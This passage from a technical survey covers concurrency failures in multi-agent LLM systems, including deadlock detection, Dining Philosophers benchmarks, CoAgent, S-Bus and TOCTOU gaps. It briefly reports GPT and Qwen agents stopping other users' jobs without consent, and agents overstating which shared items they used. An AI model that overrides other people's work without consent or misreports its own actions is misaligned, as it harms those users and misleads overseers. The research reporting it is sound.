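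Agno, another agent framework, has separate limits of this kind. Its OSManager allows a coordinator eight tool calls per run and a specialist 24 per invocation. If the coordinator uses all eight calls on specialists, they can make up to 8 × 24 = 192 calls in total.

Limits on turns multiply faster still, because a model can request several tool calls in one turn. TanStack's *maxIterations*, a page on another toolkit's limit on model turns, warns about this. If each agent at all three levels has ten turns, and the coordinator and specialists each start four agents per turn, there can be 40 specialists and 1,600 helpers, and the helpers can take 16,000 turns in total.

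If all the agents draw on a single budget of 200 calls, the job stops at 200 however many levels of delegation there are. However, one busy branch can use up the budget and leave none for the others. To prevent this, developers can give each branch a fixed share of the total, as long as sub-agents draw on their parent's share instead of receiving a new budget.

Whether a turn limit ends a loop depends on where the limit is set as well as its size. Hou and colleagues point out that a limit on an inner agent does not bound an outer loop that keeps calling that agent. For example, if a writer agent is limited to ten turns and a reviewer rejects every draft, each new call to the writer may restart the count.

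### Finding a deadlock when no one sees the whole graph

Turn limits and token budgets do not end a deadlock, because a blocked agent takes no turns and uses no tokens. A time limit does, but it can also cut off an agent that is only waiting for a slow reply and may, after twenty minutes, be about to receive a good answer.

If one program records which agents are waiting for which others, it can search that record, called a wait-for graph, for a cycle. Agents that run on different companies' servers may have no such program. Agent A's server has a record that A is waiting for agent B, but not of what B is waiting for.

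Chandy, Misra and Haas solved this problem with short messages called probes. Each probe names the agent that started the search, the sender and the receiver. In the three-agent deadlock, where A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for A, the search goes as follows:

1. A has been waiting for some time, so the program that runs A sends the probe (A, A, B) to B.
2. B's program checks that B is blocked and still owes A an answer. Both are true, so it notes that it has seen A's search and sends (A, B, C) to C.
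3. C's program makes the same checks and sends (A, C, A) to A.
4. A's program receives a probe from its own search, which means that A is indirectly waiting for itself. It reports a deadlock.

The search takes three messages, and each program needs to know only whom its own agent is waiting for and who is waiting for that agent's answer. The programs have to handle the probes because a blocked agent's model is not running. If C were working instead of waiting, its program would discard the probe, and A would keep waiting and perhaps search again later.

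The note in step 2 keeps the search from looping. Suppose a fourth agent, D, is waiting for A. D's probe travels from A to B to C and back to A, where A's program recognizes the search and drops the probe. The number of agents that have not yet seen the search shrinks at every hop, so the search must end. D never gets its probe back because it is waiting for an agent in the cycle but is not part of the cycle.

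This version of the method works only when each agent needs every answer it is waiting for. Suppose A could get the table layout from either B or an idle agent, E. Chandy and colleagues handle this case with queries and replies. A's program sends a query to both B and E. Each blocked agent's program passes the query on to every agent that could unblock it, and replies only when all of them have replied. A program that receives the same query again while its agent is still blocked replies at once. If an agent is free to work, its program does not reply. A's program reports a deadlock only if it gets replies from both B and E. Since E is free, its program does not reply, and A's program does not report a deadlock.

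Agents that give up waiting can cause false alarms. If B abandons its request to C just after B's program forwards the probe, the probe may still travel back to A, whose program then reports a deadlock that no longer exists. The method also requires the programs to detect when an agent is blocked. An agent that sends a question and then checks its mailbox every minute looks active, so its program will discard any probe it receives.

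Probes cannot detect a livelock, such as the complaint that A, B and C keep passing to one another, because only the programs of blocked agents start or forward probes. Probes also miss the endless chain of new copies. The older copies are waiting, but a probe stops when it reaches the newest one, which is still working. A list of ancestors that recorded each agent's role would catch that chain as soon as it reached a second A.

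Livelock is also harder to prove than deadlock. Agents in a closed cycle of waits cannot proceed unless one of them gives up or something outside intervenes, so the state of the system at one moment is enough to establish a deadlock. Whether a conversation will end, though, depends on what the models write next. Even if a worker and a reviewer have been undoing each other's changes for a long time, the next version might satisfy both. A deterministic program that returns to the same state with the same inputs will repeat itself forever, but an agent's context grows with every turn, and its model may respond differently even to the same text. A monitor can flag a long exchange as suspicious and a bound can stop it, but neither establishes that the agents would never have finished.

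## Experiments on agents competing for limited resources

Experiments can measure failure rates, which reports from working systems lack, because researchers count every run, including the successful ones. The standard test for deadlock is the Dining Philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their right, none can ever eat, because each is waiting for a left fork that a neighbor is holding.

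### Five language models at the table

In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), every agent at the table is a copy of the same LLM. At each timestep, an agent grabs its left fork, grabs its right fork, releases what it holds, or waits. An agent that gets both forks eats for one timestep, and the program then puts the forks back. Agents see only their own state and whether their two forks are free. If two agents grab the same fork at once, the lower-numbered agent gets it.

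Each run lasted up to 30 timesteps, and each condition had 20 or 30 runs. In sequential play, the agents moved one at a time and could see the effect of earlier moves. In simultaneous play, they all chose before seeing what the others did.

| Player (five agents, no messages) | Deadlock, simultaneous play | 95% interval | Deadlock, sequential play |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0% |
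| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 11.2–46.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 34.2–74.2% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 48.1–85.5% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 74.4–96.5% | 0% |

In simultaneous play, all five models deadlocked more often than a program that moved at random, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could easily be due to chance. The random program averaged 0.30 meals per timestep, more than Gemini or Llama but less than the other three models, which averaged about 0.45 until they finished or deadlocked.

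Copies of one model tend to reason alike and so make the same move. In a three-agent run from an earlier version of the study, each copy of GPT-5.2 saw that both its forks were free, decided that a consistent order would help, and took its right fork first, which deadlocked them immediately. Taking forks in a consistent order is the textbook remedy, but the order has to rank the forks themselves, and the agents had applied it to left and right.

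### Why an ordering rule works

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the simultaneous game for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per timestep, whole table |
| :- | -: | -: |
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.557 |
| Memory of the last five timesteps | 90% | 0.272 |
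| Prompt to predict what neighbors will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.275 |
| Ordering rule in the prompt | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.111 |

A single round of messages did little because each message arrived one timestep late, after its sender had already moved. GPT-5.2 agents also did what they had announced only 29% of the time in the five-agent game, and messages raised their deadlock rate from 25% to 65%. With three rounds, agents could respond to one another's plans before anyone moved, but each run needed four to five times as many model calls.

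Under the ordering rule, even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents take the left fork first. This prevents deadlock, in which all five agents hold one fork each and wait for another. If agent 0 holds the fork on its right, which is also agent 1's left fork, then agent 1 must be holding its own right fork, and so on around the table. Deadlock therefore requires every agent to hold the fork on the same side. Under the rule, agents 0 and 1 both start with the fork between them. Only one can get it, and the other waits with no fork, so deadlock cannot occur. The rule is equivalent to having every agent take forks in one fixed order, a remedy that Coffman and colleagues described in 1971.

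The rule prevents deadlock but not starvation. Working through it by hand for 30 timesteps gives 22 meals: ten for agent 2, six each for agents 0 and 4, and none for agents 1 and 3. Those two always start with a fork that a lower-numbered neighbor also tries to take, and they lose every tie. These counts match the reported 0.733 meals per timestep and fairness score of 0.409, where 1 means equal shares. Neither figure varied across the 20 runs, so the agents seem to have followed the rule perfectly.

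Ten agents deadlock less often because a deadlock requires all ten to hold the fork on the same side. This result depends on the seating arrangement, in which each agent competes with only two neighbors. Adding agents would not have helped Cursor's team because all twenty of its agents competed for one lock.

### The protocol or the model

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that these deadlocks come from the protocol around the agents, not from a lack of ability in the model. The Gemini results support this conclusion, since the model's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 0% when its instructions changed. But the protocol cannot be the whole explanation, because the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% under the same protocol. The researchers tested the prompts and extra message rounds on only one model, and even for that model, zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate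 of up to 16%.

The models differ more in sequential play. Three never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in 60% of runs, even though its agents could see the effect of every earlier move. Many of these were not strict deadlocks, because the benchmark also counts runs that go too long without progress as deadlocks. Claude agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting in the deadlocked runs, compared with 11% for Gemini agents in runs that did not deadlock. In the Claude runs that reached the time limit, agents alternated between waiting and useless grabs, and none of them got a second fork or put one down. The agents were not waiting on one another in a closed circle, so a different choice by one agent could have ended the stall.

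All these models have since been superseded. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), published in June 2026 by the same researchers, tested newer ones. It counted a deadlock only when the agents formed a full circle, each waiting for the next. With five agents and 30 runs per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%.

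These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the agents took turns in a shuffled order for only five rounds, could see which neighbor held a fork, and had a warning about deadlock in their prompt. The experiment also had no random player for comparison. The runs show that taking turns does not reliably prevent deadlock, and that newer models still differ widely under the same protocol.

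The experiments also show that a model can have a low deadlock rate and still fail completely. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of runs, but its agents never ate a meal. Even Claude Opus 4.7's five agents together ate only about 2.6 meals per run.

### Identical agents and two servers

Agents can also waste a shared resource without blocking one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a choice between two simulated servers. In the main test, nine agents each have one unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. Server A can process six jobs and server B two, so the group can finish at most eight. The agents know that A has recovered from a failure, but they cannot see one another's choices.

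Four of the five models sent nearly every job to A, leaving B idle, and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored B and finished 4.88 on average. Each agent was trying only to complete its own job, but selfishness does not explain the crowding. If the other eight agents all choose A, a selfish agent would choose B, where it is certain to succeed, over A, where its chance is two-thirds.

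The crowding comes from identical prompts, which give every agent the same probability of choosing A. Even at the best possible probability, about 74%, nine agents choosing independently finish only 7.40 jobs on average. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit in *Theory of Scene* for agents that must all choose different targets. If *N* agents choose independently among *K* targets with the same probabilities, the chance that no two collide is at most (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*)…(1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*). This limit is 87.5% for two agents and eight targets, and under 4% for five agents and five targets. Making the model's output more random cannot raise the chance above it.

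Agents therefore need to differ in some way and to act on that difference. In a simulated task that required two agents to pick up different balls, Yuan and colleagues labeled one agent Leader and the other Follower. With randomness turned off, the pair never completed the task, because the labels did not indicate which agent should take which ball.

Ezaki and colleagues added an unexplained number to each agent's prompt. When all nine agents in a group had the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol finished 5.12 jobs on average, and when their numbers differed it finished 7.25. Gemini improved from 5.50 to 7.25. Both arrangements used the same set of prompts, divided among the groups differently, so the gain came from the differences within each group. GPT-6.1 Sol had apparently developed its own rule for using the number. In one test, it chose B two-thirds of the time when its number was above 0.7 and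 never when it was below.

The same change did not help Claude Haiku 5.5, which chose A every time, and barely helped GPT-6 Luna. Haiku spread its jobs well only when the prompt specified which numbers should go to which server. Luna did worse when a rule covered only some of the numbers, and a complete rule was no better than the partial one. This is stronger evidence against a purely protocol-based explanation than the variation in *DPBench*, because here the researchers made the same protocol change for several current models and only some benefited.

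### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

The philosophers and the server users were copies of one model with interchangeable goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement:

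- **Token budget:** 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs.
- **Merge queue:** four programmers want their changes included in a release, but there are only one or two machines to test them. The score is the value of the changes merged in time.
- **Clinic:** patients need urgent appointments on a full calendar. An agent must book each one by a deadline and find a new time for the patient it displaces.
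- **Personal assistants:** 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking. The score is how often the result honors one person's request.

The table gives average scores for the two Claude models in teams whose agents could message one another. For the budget and the merge queue, 100% is the best achievable result.

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
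| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| Personal assistants | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

The token budget is the clearest example of how a team can fail without a deadlock. In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that would use 288 million tokens, but the budget is only 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, before any job has finished, so some agents have to cancel or pause jobs early. Two of the users had made this easy, one by saying that a partial run was fine and the other by saying that Friday was soon enough.

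Larger teams were less likely to intervene, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Teams that could not exchange messages reached 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

### Conflicting interests or poor timing

A team can do worse than a coordinator because its agents have conflicting goals, or because their goals are compatible but they act on outdated information. The main comparison in *Worse Together* cannot separate these causes, because the coordinator both serves every user and receives all their requests in a single context. Isolating the effect of conflicting goals would have required a team of several agents working for one user, which the comparison did not include. The researchers' attempts to fix the teams provide some indirect evidence.

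Agents acted at the same time only in the personal-assistant setting. In the other three settings they took turns, so they could not collide as the philosophers did, but a message could still arrive too late to be useful.

In the merge queue, Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents a common goal through a written charter, which told them to treat the four changes as one release and agree on an order. Across the three scenarios, the charter raised the team's average score by only about two or three points for both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Giving the agents the release manager's order of priority helped Opus 5 much more, raising its average from 81% to about 96%. Sonnet 5 reached only about 83% with the order alone, but about 98% when the researchers also told the agent with the lowest priority to stand down. That extra instruction made Opus 5 perform worse.

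The agents' main difficulty in the merge queue therefore seems to have been deciding whose work came first, not a lack of shared purpose. However, the tests that gave teams a ranking had only four or five runs per scenario, and the coordinator never received that ranking.

Timing mattered more for the personal assistants. In one scenario, a man with celiac disease asks for two cheap side dishes so that his colleagues can have proper meals within a $92 budget. Honoring his request hardly requires a compromise, since it makes the others' orders easier to fit, yet teams often failed to honor such requests. Across the four models tested in this setting, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of the runs that produced an order, but the message had reached that agent's context in only 47–67%. Messages could enter an agent's context only after its current turn ended,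 and by then it might already have placed the order.

To test this explanation, the researchers reran failed episodes with and without a block that prevented checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1% of reruns with the block and 45.5% without it, and Sonnet 5 in 62.3% and 30.3%. Many failures were therefore stale reads that a simple check could prevent. Even when the request was in context, agents honored it only 56–68% of the time, so late messages do not explain all the failures.

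For the token budget, adding a lead agent improved scores at every team size. The lead may have resolved conflicts between users, or the change may simply have made one agent responsible for acting. GPT and Qwen agents did put their own users first, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because someone had to cut jobs to stay within the budget.

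In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Neither conflicting interests nor late information explains most of their failures. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had all of them in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. Stricter booking instructions raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though the coordinator did not have those instructions. In clinic episodes run both with and without a message channel, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without the channel and 69.5% with it.

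## Experiments on agents changing the same live state

The philosophers and the merge-queue agents acted in turns or timesteps that the researchers controlled. Agents that operate a real system act whenever their models finish generating a response, and their changes often take effect at once. Lyu and colleagues used the canary case from their Kubernetes cluster and nine other cases to compare ways of preventing the resulting conflicts.

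### How the canary got the bad version

In the canary case, agent A was repairing services that ran a faulty version while agent B made a trial copy of one of them, geo.

| Time | Action | Consequence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Start | A lists the services and finds three on the bad version, including geo. | The list fixes what A will repair. |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's version, which is still the bad one. | B plans to copy that version. |
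| 6.1 s | B creates the canary. | A's list is now incomplete. |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list. | The canary no longer matches geo. |

In database theory, if one agent reads something that another agent later changes, the reader must come first in any equivalent serial order. A listed the services before B added the canary, so A must come before B. But B read geo before A repaired it, so B must also come before A. A run without such a cycle is always serializable. This run has a cycle, and its outcome matches neither order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have repaired the canary too.

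Restricting each agent's writes to its own territory did not help because each agent could still read, and depended on, something the other changed. Extending the rule to reads would have shut B out of the cluster, since A had to inspect all of it. Coding agents can work on private copies of a repository and merge them later, but a live cluster can't be copied and merged in this way.

### Locking, retrying and sending notices

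Two-phase locking is one of two standard ways databases guarantee serializability. A participant takes a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it writes, and keeps every lock until it finishes. Several participants can hold shared locks on the same item, but while one holds an exclusive lock, no other can lock that item.

When Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary case with two-phase locking, both agents read widely at first, taking many shared locks. B then needed an exclusive lock to add the canary to the part of the cluster that A had locked for reading, and A needed an exclusive lock on geo, which B had locked for reading. They deadlocked after about 16 seconds. A deadlock detector undid B's work and restarted it, and B had to wait again until A finished. The canary ended up on the good version, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents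 ran one after the other.

Optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor applied to its shared task file, uses no locks. In its full form, when a participant tries to finish, the system checks whether anything the participant read has changed. If so, the participant discards its work and starts again. B had read the state of the whole cluster at the start, so each of A's three repairs invalidated B's work. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

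Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to avoid both the waiting and the wholesale restarts. It is a layer of software that every tool call passes through, and it works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent ranks them. The final result must match a run in which they worked one at a time in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, it gets the value it would have seen at its place in the order, as far as CoAgent can tell at that point. The value leaves out changes by lower-ranked agents, which come later in the order.
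3. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the reader's context. The reader decides whether its plan is affected and repairs only the parts that are.
4. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the one that came too early, applies the other and then restores the right sequence. To make this possible, every tool that changes something registers an undo action in advance. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, has to wait until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

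The ranking keeps the notices from going on forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 16. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and another has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent were notified of the other's changes, each correction would trigger another, and the numbers would keep shrinking. With a ranking, the first agent sets *x* to 8, and the second, once notified, sets *y* to 4 and stops.

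In the canary case, A ranked above B. When A repaired geo, B received a notice, read geo again and corrected the canary with a single command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than the run with no coordination.

### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

The canary was one of ten test cases. Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, a set of repair jobs on a live cluster. Neither benchmark includes conflicts between agents, so they wrote a second task to conflict with each one. They ran every pair ten times under each method, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash. A trial passed if the final state matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

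| Method | Canary case | Speed, all ten cases | Tokens, all ten cases | Main problem |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | :- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s, correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | No work in parallel |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | about 1.5 | about 1.0 | Only 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s, correct | 1.04 | substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s, correct | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial |
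| CoAgent | 32.8 s, correct | 1.4 | 1.15 | Agents misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

Both database methods prevented most wrong results but lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel, while CoAgent kept most of that benefit. The uncoordinated agents' 13% pass rate comes from tasks with a conflict built in, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary tasks conflict. Every case also involved just two agents. A larger team would produce more notices, and a low-ranked agent might have to revise its work repeatedly.

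CoAgent's guarantee of serializability depends on the model. The proof assumes that an agent can do its task correctly when running alone, that it acts only through tools that declare what they read and write, and that it judges every notice correctly. The last assumption failed in five of the hundred trials. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate could be from about 2% to 11%. An agent that wrongly dismisses a notice can still report success, so some silent failures remain.

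CoAgent assumes that tools declare what they touch, but the commands of an agent with unrestricted use of a command line don't. CoAgent therefore includes another agent that builds suitable tools on request. Over 71 cluster tasks, this agent built 25 tools, and all 12 that changed anything had a working undo action. Undoing a change restores the cluster but cannot reverse what a customer did in the meantime.

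### Reconstructing what an agent has read

Any check for stale reads needs a record of what each agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) builds that record from network traffic, so agents don't have to declare what they read. The shared state consists of named pieces of text with version numbers, which agents fetch and save through a server.

Khan defines a structural race by the order of events alone. Two agents read the same version of an item, and both save edits as successors to that version without rereading the item after the first save. An earlier draft defined a race by its outcome, as a final state that no valid route to the goal could produce. Reviewers objected that this was circular, because nobody had specified what counted as valid. The structural definition can be checked mechanically, but it also covers harmless races.

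S-Bus also catches stale reads across items. In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django, a web framework. Two of them read a shared description of the database, which lists PostgreSQL, and start writing a migration script and tests. A third agent then changes the description to SQLite. An ordinary version check would let the first two save their work, because no other agent has changed the script or the tests. S-Bus rejects both saves because its log shows that the agents read version 3 of the description, which is now at version 4. The agents then reread the description and revise their work.

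To test this, Khan had four agents design a data pipeline in 80 trials across eight subject areas. Each agent wrote one part and read all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves were based on an out-of-date version of another part, compared with none of 638 with the check on. The rate without the check was between 90% and 94% in every subject area, which suggests that the experiment's scheduling of the agents caused it. The check also made agents repeat a lot of work. Each trial called for 16 saves, and S-Bus rejected an average of 14 to 16 attempts per trial.

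Khan also stress-tested S-Bus and two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis. The systems rejected 427,308 of 472,750 attempted writes as conflicts and accepted no stale writes. All three were equally safe, so S-Bus's advantage is that it records reads automatically, not that it rejects conflicts better.

The record is hard to complete because agents often rely on items they fetched many steps earlier. In a study of 8,400 steps on coding tasks, 73.9% of the references to shared items came from an agent's conversation history instead of a new request. S-Bus can still check most of these because its log keeps earlier requests. In a later experiment, the log contained 99.8% of the items that agents reported using.

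But agents overstate what they use. Khan had an LLM judge and a human annotator examine 400 pairings of a step with a shared item. The judge concluded that agents had not used 32% of the items they listed, and the human put the figure at 49%. Both gave a clear yes or no in only 93 of the 400 cases, so these rates are rough. A system that relied on the agents' own lists would reject good work because of changes to items the agents never used. A log of requests can cause the same problem, since agents also fetch items they don't use.

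Preventing structural races did not reliably improve the results. In 600 trials in which each agent had its own item to write, the final work was equally coherent whether the agents had read fresh or stale versions. When several agents edited one text, S-Bus made contradictions more common because it preserved every agent's contribution, including the incompatible ones. An LLM judge found contradictions in every final text with the check on and in 85.6% with it off.

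Khan's later paper, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026), suggests that retrying can add much less overhead than Lyu and colleagues found. Khan compared locking and optimistic control on three small workloads with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Optimistic control added about 8% to token use on one workload and no detectable amount on the others. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude.

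The two sets of results are compatible because a conflict discarded different amounts of work in each. In a separate test with more conflicts, Khan found that each rejection required about one extra model response. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, an agent lost all its work on the task. Optimistic control therefore wastes much less work if agents save and check their work in small steps, though an agent that has already changed a live system can't always divide its task that way.

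### The gap between checking and acting

A stale read can also cause an agent working alone to make a mistake, if a person or another program changes the state between the agent's check and its action. Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU).

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems. Each task needs at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong judged that in 56 of the tasks, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, so a change between the two calls could cause an error. These labels don't record whether such errors occurred.

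Three remedies were tested with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of plans with a gap between check and action only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 14% of the gaps in the agent's own plans. The most effective remedy was to fuse two tools into one, so that the check and the action ran without a model step in between. In the messaging system, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

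With all three remedies, the share of runs with a gap fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that the researchers labeled 55 of the 66 plans as having a gap. It probably counts only the gaps that the monitor detected, in which case both percentages leave out most of them.

Browser agents face the same problem because web pages change while they load. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on the Forbes home page that chooses where to click, but an advertisement appears over that spot first, so the click opens the advertisement. Jiang, Liu and colleagues found this problem in every kind of browser agent among the ten they tested, including agents that read a page's code and agents that look at screenshots. They propose watching the page while the agent plans and cancelling the action if a relevant part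 changes. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

A shorter gap between checking data and writing it makes a collision less likely but still possible. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this on a PostgreSQL database in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. One of their methods checked the data immediately before writing, but as a separate step. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of its writes were unsafe. When they forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% were unsafe, the same as with no check.

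Making the check part of the write closes the gap, but the system still has to decide which changes should block an action. Suppose an agent is about to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. If someone adds an audit note to the snapshot, publishing it is still safe. If the snapshot fails a new validation, it is not. Both events change the version number. The researchers ran 16 kinds of operation with harmful and harmless changes landing just before the write:

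| Check built into the write | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% |
| Has this item's version changed? | 0% | 80% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% | 0% |

Checking the conditions works best, but only if someone has written down all the relevant ones. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as deleting a file just after another job had started to depend on it. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three.

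The safety of a version check also depends on where the version number comes from. When the software recorded which version the agent had read, no unsafe writes got through. When the model had to repeat the number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version.

The researchers then measured how often agents retried after a check had blocked them, in cases where no retry would be safe. Agents retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown an out-of-date copy of the data. Showing them the current data reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%.

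These small open models varied widely. When given the current data but no explanation, Llama 3.2 3B retried 86.7% of the time and Qwen3 4B only 1.2%. CoAgent's notices also give the new value without explaining what it means, so its 5% error rate might be quite different with another model or more explicit notices.

### How much of the problem is concurrency?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor coordination or communication are failures of concurrency control. They limit the claim to systems in which agents share state they can change and reason for a long time between actions. If they are right, developers should add version checks and isolation before trying to improve communication between agents.

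Much of Yang and colleagues' evidence comes from relabeling other researchers' results. They attribute the failures that Cemri and colleagues classed as misalignment between agents to stale reads and inconsistent state, although that study has no category for race conditions. They also cite a benchmark called Silo-Bench, in which 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting an answer too early. They blame this on the lack of a barrier, a point where every agent must wait for the others. But agents that were free to wait might equally have submitted early because they misjudged when they had enough information.

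Khan cites the same study as showing that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph systems, but Khan's later paper describes concurrency failures as largely absent from such classifications. The later reading fits the study's published categories better.

In a more direct test, Lyu and colleagues ran the same agents on the same tasks both together and one at a time. Nearly all the failures disappeared when the agents ran one at a time, but they had chosen tasks that would conflict. How often conflicts occur on other tasks depends heavily on how the work is arranged. In Khan's later study, stale reads affected 100% of sessions in which an editor and a reviewer both read a document before changing it, 35% of sessions in which three agents processed a support ticket, and 1% of sessions in which a planner finished before an executor began. Khan designed these workloads and does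 not offer the rates as estimates for real systems. Khan also used the project's own test to reproduce a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application released by ByteDance.

Yang and colleagues argue that conflicts become almost certain as teams grow, however good the model is. For example, if each pair of agents has an independent 2% chance of a conflict, the chance of at least one is 6% for three agents and 98% for twenty. Better models might still avoid some of these failures, but no model can take account of a change it has not seen.

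The canary case only partly supports that reply. Lyu and colleagues say that no stronger model would have acted differently, since every reading was accurate when the agent made it. But A noticed the canary in its final check, and a model with better judgment might have looked at the canary's version, or at least warned someone. B could also have read geo again before reporting success. Both precautions would make this failure less likely, though they can't rule it out, because a change can always arrive after an agent's last check.

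Running agents one at a time is a stronger alternative, at least for small teams. In the ten test cases, CoAgent took about 29% less time than serial execution, but it used 15% more tokens and produced a wrong result in about one trial in twenty. Many operators of a live cluster would reasonably prefer the slower serial execution. In Khan's comparison on coding tasks, AutoGen, a framework whose supervisor put subtasks in sequence, completed 88–90% of the tasks, while agents working in parallel through S-Bus completed 70–74%.

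A single agent may be enough for some work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several steps of reasoning. With equal thinking budgets, the single agent did as well or better unless it had trouble using its context. The tasks involved no shared live state, so the results are not evidence that agents in a team interfere with one another.

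Running agents one at a time gives up more speed as teams grow. Khan measured a fourfold speedup from running four agents in parallel and nearly ninefold from running eight. Serial execution also doesn't prevent changes from outside the team. The browser agent that clicked on the advertisement had no teammates, and a customer or an engineer can change a database while the only agent using it is computing its next step. Even agents that take turns therefore need a check built into the write if anyone else can change the same data.

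## Coding agents working in parallel on one repository

Programmers have long used version control to avoid overwriting one another's work. Each edits a separate copy of the code, and the tools check for conflicts when the copies are merged. Coding agents use the same tools, often in public repositories, so researchers can compare records of the agents' conflicts with results from controlled experiments.

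### Branches and the conflicts Git misses

A repository holds a project's code and history, which Git usually manages. An agent works on a branch, a separate line of changes, and then opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to merge the branch into the main version. Agents on one computer can each have a worktree, a separate folder for one branch. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that worktrees move conflicts from editing, when nothing reports them, to merging, when Git does. The agents still share databases and network ports. Many developers also divide the work to keep agents from interfering with each other, as did 11 of the 14 interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026).

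To merge two branches, Git finds their latest common version and compares each branch with it. If the changes are in different places, Git keeps them all. If both branches changed the same lines differently, or one deleted a file that the other edited, Git reports a textual conflict, which a person or an agent has to resolve.

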